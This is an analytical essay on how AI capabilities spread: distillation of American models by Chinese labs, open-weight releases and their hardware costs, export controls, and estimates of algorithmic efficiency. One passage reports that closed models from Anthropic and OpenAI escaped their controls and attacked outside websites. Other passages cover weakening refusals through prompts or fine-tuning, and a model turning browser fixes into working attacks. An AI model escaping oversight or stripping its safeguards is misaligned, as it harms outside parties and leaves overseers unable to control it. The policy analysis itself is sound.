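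Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to distillation campaigns. It blamed companies in China, including Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Business Times. OpenAI has accused people linked to Moonshot of the same practice. On 8 September three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026).

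Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. That could be true even if the company also used distillation, because a better design and better training data can both improve a model. Other Chinese companies have denied the accusations or declined to comment.

Evidence of distillation also comes from sources other than Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the developers they accuse. According to GSMinfo, Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that developers were training on American models' answers. Someone familiar with Z.ai's plans also told Reuters that better defences against distillation had helped to delay GLM-5.5. If that is true, Z.ai had been using those answers.

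None of this shows how much of the Chinese companies' progress depends on distillation. If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 200 billion tokens, little more than 1 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to replace ordinary training. But worked solutions to hard problems are much more useful for training than average internet text, and a model can learn how to reason or use tools from a small number of them.

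The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Chinese models do worse on cyber tasks. American models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so rivals can collect few good answers to train on.

Anthropic and OpenAI can defend themselves by closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning, but they still have to show customers some answers. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot has switched to Google's and Meta's models as its sources. A supplier that refuses can therefore do little unless the others refuse too.

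### Research of their own

Chinese laboratories have also contributed methods that any developer can use, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention. An ordinary language model compares each token with every earlier one, so 100,000 tokens require about 5 billion comparisons. Comparing each token with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier tokens reduces this to about 200 million, although choosing those tokens takes some extra work. *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes Z.ai's use of the method in GLM-5. Z.ai also claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion.

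American laboratories can use techniques that DeepSeek publishes, so Chinese research may speed up the leading AI developers as well as those behind them. By contrast, China's CFC makers mostly repeated a process that chemists had known since the 1890s, and DuPont learned nothing from a new plant in Shandong. Restricting chips also gives Chinese AI companies more reason to look for methods that need fewer of them.

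Yet Chinese AI companies are easier to cut off than the CFC makers were. The CFC factories could get their raw materials, carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, at home, but Moonshot needs rented Nvidia chips, and any company that relies on distillation needs access to better models than its own. If American companies paused for six months, a Chinese company that learned mainly from their models' answers would find it hard to overtake them. One with its own methods and enough chips could catch up, since most estimates put the Chinese lag at about six months.

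### What Beijing and Washington have offered

The Montreal Protocol gave China more time to comply, money to close its factories, and relief from trade restrictions if it joined. No AI treaty offers Chinese laboratories anything comparable. Like the Protocol's trade restrictions, the November chip rule withholds something that outsiders want. But it applies to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, even one that accepts limits on its models.

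The Protocol's compensation formula would also work badly here. The Multilateral Fund paid mainly for lost profits, but a company that expects losses until 2030 would have few profits to claim. Its owners would want compensation based on the value they hope it will reach.

Beijing's proposals have emphasised cooperation and access more than limits. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to help developing countries learn from China's experience. Some Chinese companies have shown restraint voluntarily. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was good at finding ways into computer systems.

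Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

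Describing its aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be useful groundwork for a treaty, because a limit on capability requires both sides to measure it the same way, but they would not commit either side to slowing down.

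Six days later the Commerce Department announced the chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump had suggested that week that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer its best. He did not tie the offer to any promise about safety.

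Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails, but does not explain what they would be. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent described a narrower understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

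The military understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not affect how Moonshot or Anthropic trains a model. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

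## Open-weight models and the missing production plant

Most Chinese developers near the frontier publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them without the developer's help. A new CFC producer needed a plant before it could sell any CFCs, whereas a company that downloads a model skips the equivalent stage because the developer has already trained it. One release can give thousands of companies a capability that a single company used to control, even if the number of companies able to train such a model does not grow.

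### What a developer publishes

An open-weight release is mainly a very large file of parameters, with a description of how they fit together. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that developers still keep their training data and training code private. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers publish those too. Users who have only the weights can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), but they can't repeat the original training. Their position is like that of DuPont customers with an endless supply of CFC-12 but no drawings of the plant that made it.

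An open-weight model's licence may set conditions on its use. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, about three weeks after making the model available through its own service. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, companies may adapt the model and use it commercially, but they need a separate licence to offer it to others as a service. Such terms do little to restrain anyone Mistral cannot find and sue.

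### Running a trillion-parameter model

Mistral (2026) gives Large 4's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Like DeepSeek's V3, it is a mixture of experts. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, and each step uses four of them plus one that is always active. This saves calculation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the others. The weights take up:

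memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Engineers can round the parameters to fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table shows the smallest number of Nvidia chips that could hold Large 4's weights, given 141 gigabytes of memory on each H200 and 180 on each newer B200.

| Bits per parameter | Size of weights | H200s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
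| 16 | 2,100 GB | 15 | 12 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 525 GB | 4 | 3 |

Mistral's own examples all use eight chips, according to news.at. With 8-bit weights, eight H200s would have only 78 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on, so a user with long documents would want B200s or the 4-bit version. For Mistral's previous large model, which had 675 billion parameters, vLLM's guide *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists eight H200s with 8-bit weights or four B200s with 4-bit weights. Both setups leave several hundred gigabytes free, which suggests that the table's numbers are bare minimums.

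Renting eight H200s at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $210,000 a year. Buying them would cost about $200,000, at the average of $25,000 each that Nvidia earned on the H100's generation. Few individuals could afford that, but many companies, universities and criminal groups could.

Renting a server makes sense only for heavy users. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output, so the $24 it takes to rent a server for an hour would buy about 11.4 million. To match that, the server would have to produce nearly 3,200 tokens per second, enough for about a hundred people receiving 30 tokens per second each. The break-even point is lower for customers who send long documents, because Mistral also charges for input.

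Some models need more hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, more than eight H200s can hold. But smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### Why nobody can take a release back

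At 8 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 fits on a two-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in under two and a half hours. Every copy is identical to the original, so if a government erased 990 of 1,000 copies, the owners of the other ten could replace them within a day.

NVIDIA's open letter in support of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Twenty-five companies and other organisations signed the letter in July.

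A closed model is much easier to withdraw than an open-weight one. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No order to Mistral could withdraw Large 4 in this way. Mistral can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

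### Making and copying

Few companies can train a strong open model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which would cost about $8 million at $2 an hour for an H100, before salaries and experiments. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meituan, Mistral, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai have all built models with around a trillion parameters or more, and all have published weights. Even with a few American companies added, probably only ten or twelve developers decide whether the world gets a new open model near the frontier, fewer than the eighteen or so CFC producers of 1981.

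The number of producers matters less once a model's weights are public. CFC output depended on plants and raw materials, so a country that ignored the Montreal Protocol could add only as much gas as its factories could make. But a single company that publishes a dangerous model supplies the whole world. A treaty that bound nine out of ten producers would have covered most CFC production, whereas the same coverage of AI developers might achieve almost nothing against open weights.

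The gas left in old refrigerators and foam is a closer parallel to open-weight models, because a ban on production doesn't remove it. But that stock shrinks over time. If 4 per cent leaked out each year, half would be gone in 17 years, and technicians could collect and destroy some of the rest in the meantime. The number of copies of a model, by contrast, can grow without any further training.

Old models become less useful to attackers as defenders fix the software flaws that those models can find. But if a model could give real help with a biological weapon, that help would be just as dangerous ten years later.

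Hardware is the nearest thing an open model has to a production plant, since every running copy needs some. At the end of 2025, owners other than Chinese companies and the five American hyperscalers had the equivalent of about 4.8 million H100s, enough for 600,000 eight-chip servers. The supply of chips therefore limits the total use of an open model but hardly limits who can have one.

### How far behind open models are

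In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since 2023, or about 7 points on its Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. After a closed model first shows a new capability, governments and companies therefore have roughly three to four months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same capability.

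The true lag may be longer. At the index's recent rate of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Part of the mismatch may come from how Epoch AI pairs models, because the frontier rises in jumps. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153 in the same edition of the index. K2.6's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 148 to 159 that includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI released three days later.

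An average also hides differences between skills. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the best open model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. On a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate would give eight months, the lag CAISI found for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, some of which run them badly.

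A model that is months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It succeeded against six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Whether safeguards survive release

A company that sells access to a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter the questions and answers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. Only the trained refusals come with published weights. Someone who runs the model privately can leave out the filters, and no company monitors their use. Further training can also weaken the refusals, because they depend on the same parameters as the model's other behaviour.

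Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it has measured for an open model. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is:

1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%

Real attempts are not independent, since the model may refuse some requests every time and answer others on the first try. The bigger problem is that Mistral tested the model as published, so the result doesn't show how it would behave after a user altered it.

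Independent testers have found that the safeguards on Chinese open models are far easier to bypass with prompts than those on American models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Neither finding shows how much of the problem comes from publishing the weights and how much from weak safeguards.

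Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may protect against misuse better than teaching the model to refuse. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but not perfect. A user would have to teach the model the missing skill, which takes data and expertise. Weakening a refusal is easier because the model already has the skill. But defenders need to understand many of the same flaws as attackers, so a model without that knowledge may be less useful to them too.

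### Where control is still possible

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The strongest chokepoint is the developer before release, when the company can test the model, remove capabilities, delay publication or withhold the weights, and a government can require it to do any of these. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3, but after publication it had no more control over the weights than anyone else with a copy.

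Hosting sites can slow the spread of a model. Hugging Face, the best known, has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, many adapted from a much smaller number of originals. It could take down a file or ask users to identify themselves. These steps would help most in the first few hours, but they can't delete copies people have already downloaded. Users can also turn to other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or exchange files directly.

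Nvidia may soon own this point of control as well. The company announced on 3 September that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). It promised that Hugging Face would support models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan 2026). Tom's Hardware expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027 (*Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*). A regulator could then approach one company about both chips and downloads, but that company would have more influence over any rules.

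Cloud companies have more control over everyday use, because most users don't own eight accelerators. Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks run open models for their customers. They can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration has considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would not reach a criminal with a private server or a host in another country.

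Limits on large accelerator clusters can slow the training of the next open model but have little effect on the use of an existing one. The American rule of November 2026 applies to clusters of more than about 750 H100s, or roughly 94 eight-chip servers. Running a single copy of Mistral Large 4 takes far fewer chips, though the rule could still apply to a user running hundreds of copies at once.

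### Who benefits from open weights

Open weights have already increased competition. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives on why American companies use Chinese models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to the report, such figures could "drastically understate" their use because they exclude companies that run models on their own machines. The figures also exclude the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so open models' share of the whole market could be higher or lower than 60 per cent.

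The report says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The gap can be much smaller for a finished task, where Claude Opus 5 costs roughly three times as much as GLM-5.3. Part of the saving comes from competition among hosts. The Manhattan Institute explains that any company with servers can offer a model with published weights, which pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. A model trained by one company can therefore have many suppliers.

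Companies also value being able to modify a model. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Researchers can examine an open model's parameters and repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or retire it at any time.

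The June order to Anthropic shows why customers might want to depend less on a few suppliers. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it, while a company running an open model on its own servers would have kept its access. Mistral makes a similar case to European buyers, who can run Large 4 themselves without relying on an American or Chinese company.

Open models can create a different dependence, because a company that needs regular improvements still has to wait for Moonshot or Z.ai to publish them, and both companies answer to the Chinese government. The House committees see this dependence as a deliberate Chinese strategy. Uren thinks their report is vague about the security risks, and that the greater danger for the United States is that Chinese models are good enough and far cheaper.

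### The argument over limits

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July letter, and Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the other signatories. The signatories argue that open models allow more people to find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which outsiders could breach or misuse. In summer 2026, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped their controls and attacked outside websites. These incidents support the claim that closed models are not automatically safe.

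Dario Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published that month. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones, because the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also pointed to early research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which might make open weights safer.

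Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years.

The four-month lag might give a software company time to find and fix many of its own flaws, if it can use the best closed model first. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that even this is difficult, because a published fix can guide an attacker. But four months is far too short to prepare for a new pandemic. The same degree of openness could therefore be reasonable for a model that is good at programming and reckless for one that is good at designing viruses. This favours Amodei's proposal to test for particular dangers over a general rule for or against open weights.

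Testing could fail if even one model is released untested. Amodei acknowledges that the tests would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also be at risk.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, while Anthropic loses customers to cheaper ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed the letter and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. Google's and OpenAI's signatures are somewhat more surprising than Nvidia's because both companies depend on selling closed models.

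The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories that want an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security should have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The schedule would make American releases more predictable, but it would also pressure the testers to approve each model in time.

### What companies and governments do now

OpenAI and Meta support open weights more strongly in principle than in practice. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index, without publishing its weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, its best model in April 2026, only through its own service. Mistral publishes its largest model but reserves the right to license companies that host it.

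Chinese companies are becoming more selective about what they release. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model in November 2026 but withheld the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before releasing them. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to export rules that the Chinese government proposed on 16 October.

The draft would require a licence to export the weights of any model that used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, since the largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold. The ranking test is so broad that it could cover many more. The Straits Times'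 *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, in which the parameter and ranking tests apply only to models trained on data that China considers important to its security or economy.

The effect on open releases is uncertain. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before it becomes law. It also promises easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source technology. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed an interim registration for open release and overseas licensing. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that the public consultation ended on 15 November. If the Chinese government applies the rules strictly, it could block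 a model before release, the only stage at which its spread can still be stopped.

American policy has a gap at that stage. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the White House's plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models exempts open ones. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says the exemption applies to models from American companies. The exemption does little harm while those models are well behind the frontier, but it means the government doesn't review the models that a company can't withdraw. The European Union's AI Act relaxes some duties for freely licensed models, but not for those that pose a "systemic risk", which regulators presume when a model was trained with a very large amount of compute.

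## Algorithmic efficiency and the falling cost of a given capability

Even if nobody published weights, old capabilities would still spread, because developers need less compute each year to train a model that has them. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. If the capability takes C₀ today, the time until someone can have it for a smaller amount C₁ is:

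t = ln(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln(g)

xAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which would cost about $700 million at $2 an hour for an H100. At the same price, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million. If g is 3, the compute needed for the same capability falls from the first amount to the second in 3.6 years. If chips also get cheaper, so that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the cost falls from $700 million to $14 million in 2.7 years.

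Nobody knows g well. Published estimates range from about 3, which implies nearly four years, to about 60, which implies one year.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they knew the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a standard set of texts. They fitted an equation that links loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

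loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

They then treat each year of progress as equivalent to multiplying N and D by constant factors. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, so g is about 2.7. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a g from 6.3 down to 1.8.

Developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects with the equation. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, acknowledges that this objection may be devastating. The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later stages such as training a model to reason.

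Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They put 179 models on one scale, by the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, which Meta had trained by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so:

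g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which rests on only twelve models. Values of g range from 1 to 50, with 4 for the Llama 2 family alone and 20 for Llama 3.1.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had needed so far to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, and fits a line to the decline at each score. The median rate across scores is 16× per year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-documented scores is 57× per year, rounded up to 60 in the title.

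The rates for single levels vary erratically, from about 2 to 30,000. The highest is for the 45-point level, which Grok 3 reached first with a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with perhaps a tenth as much, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. A comparison within one company is less noisy. Alibaba released two Qwen models seven and a half months apart, and the newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. This gives a g of 40, but it is based on a single pair of models.

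In comments on the full post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, called the method unreliable, pointing out that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. But he agreed that 3 was too low for a developer catching up with an older model. He guessed that DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp could be matched a year after its release with about a thirteenth of the original compute, and MIRI's author guessed a twentieth. The index can't settle the matter because its tests have changed. V3.2-Exp scored 66 in September 2025, more than Claude Opus 5 scored on the harder version in August 2026.

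The table shows how long the fall from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would take under each estimate, along with Epoch AI's best guess of 10 (range 2 to 50).

| Estimate | What it measures | g | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 1.7 |
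| MIRI, median | Least compute for a given score | 16 | 1.4 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Least compute for a given score | 60 | 1.0 |

### Why catching up looks faster

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The Rosetta Stone paper measures how much the leading models gain from better methods, while MIRI looks at how cheaply anyone can repeat what a leader has already done. A follower knows that the result is possible, often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the answers of the leader's model.

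Distillation makes a large difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the model it learned from and used about 3 per cent of the compute. The Rosetta Stone paper tries to exclude distilled models, while MIRI counts them. MIRI's choice is better for estimating how long a capability stays with a few companies, because followers will use whatever help they can get. But a developer that loses access to stronger models would have a lower g.

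Better data may matter as much as better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at a g of 10 (a tenfold gain in efficiency each year), the later model should have been about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that changes in design explain that much. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to examples that other models generated for a particular purpose. Epoch AI's more modest example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, implying a g between 2 and 5.

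### Gains that depend on scale

All these figures are based on the assumption that g is the same for small and large developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

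They extend those lines to the budgets of 2023 and estimate that methods became 3,360 times more efficient after 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain was about 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the gain at the larger scale, measured in logarithms. Most of the other improvements they tested raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains.

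The experiments were very small, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them by a factor of about 100,000. They also left out changes in data. A run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is far smaller than anything a serious follower would attempt. The result implies that a student with one graphics card misses much of the benefit, but a company that can train with 10²⁵ FLOP probably gets most of it.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 released models from October 2022 to March 2025. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on one benchmark fell 50-fold. But at the frontier, greater compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, and the top model's training compute had grown about 5,000-fold.

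Differences in training data may explain why the two studies' results differ. Gundlach and colleagues held the data constant, while developers of small commercial models could select their data carefully or use larger models to generate it. Microsoft had the highest estimated efficiency in the second study, about 60 times that of small developers, and its Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic text. Efficiency varied almost as much within companies, where one model could be 40 times as efficient as another after adjusting for release date.

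Limits on chips could change the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent methods favour large runs because developers have been making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that suit small runs. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a survey by University of Chicago researchers, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A company without that much compute may have to wait for someone else to discover the next large advance.

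### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Cheaper training does not by itself let followers catch up with leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. In image recognition, for example, the cost of training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money, including those already ahead.

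A simple case shows how the effects combine. Suppose a follower always has a fraction f of the leader's training compute, and both budgets grow by a factor c each year. Better methods multiply the value of each budget by g, so both developers' effective compute grows by c × g. The follower reaches the leader's present level after:

lag = ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ ln(c × g)

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute lags the leader by ln(10) ÷ ln(15) years, or about 10 months, if both compute budgets grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3). If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, the lag shrinks to about six months. The follower never overtakes the leader, because the leader always has ten times as much effective compute.

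The formula assumes that c, g and f stay constant, that capability depends only on effective compute, and that both developers get new methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues doubt the last assumption because leading companies have stopped publishing their best methods. If the follower learns of each improvement six months late and g is 3, the lag is about two and a half months longer. Distillation shortens the lag by giving the follower capability that its own compute did not produce.

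A follower with a fixed budget does much worse. Its effective compute grows threefold a year while the leader's grows fifteenfold, so it advances at about 40 per cent of the leader's pace and falls another seven months behind each year, though it still eventually reaches each capability the leader has already reached.

The inputs are too uncertain to test the formula on Chinese developers. Their largest known training runs by October 2026 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula then gives a lag of five months using the compute estimate for GPT-5, or 14 months using the one for Grok 4. Most measured lags fall between those figures, but both American models date from 2025, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute their successors used.

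#### When a lead stops mattering

Pilz and colleagues note that followers do catch up on tasks with a performance ceiling, because the leader gains little from further progress. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would be of little use for that task.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending keeps growing. They prove that the gap between their scores shrinks towards zero on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

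The gap between a leader and a follower can therefore narrow on one measure of a skill and widen on another. Under a common scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much effective compute. At the growth rates above, the leader needs 1.7 years for that and the follower, on a fixed budget, needs 4.1. If both start with a 10 per cent error rate, their accuracy differs by 3.2 percentage points after four years and 2.2 after eight. But the follower makes nearly three times as many errors as the leader after four years and seven times as many after eight.

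A company selling long, unsupervised projects cares about relative error rates, because one mistake can spoil the whole job. A government worried about a pathogen cares more about whether a model has reached the fixed level of capability needed to help someone make it. Commercial leadership could therefore stay concentrated while a dangerous capability spread widely.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should supervise the largest spenders, who will probably encounter new dangers first, and prepare defences before others catch up. If a capability first costs $700 million to train and algorithmic progress cuts that cost by a factor of 3 each year, someone could train it for $1 million after about six years. With a factor of 16, it would take about 2.4 years. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods, and theft or open release of the model would give others the capability immediately.

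### Fixed thresholds in law

Under several laws, training compute determines which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as does China's draft export rule.

A fixed compute threshold, like the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers more companies as compute gets cheaper. Better methods also let developers reach the capabilities that worried lawmakers with less compute than the threshold. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when a law passed takes 10²⁵ after 2.1 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, or after ten months if it falls by a factor of 16.

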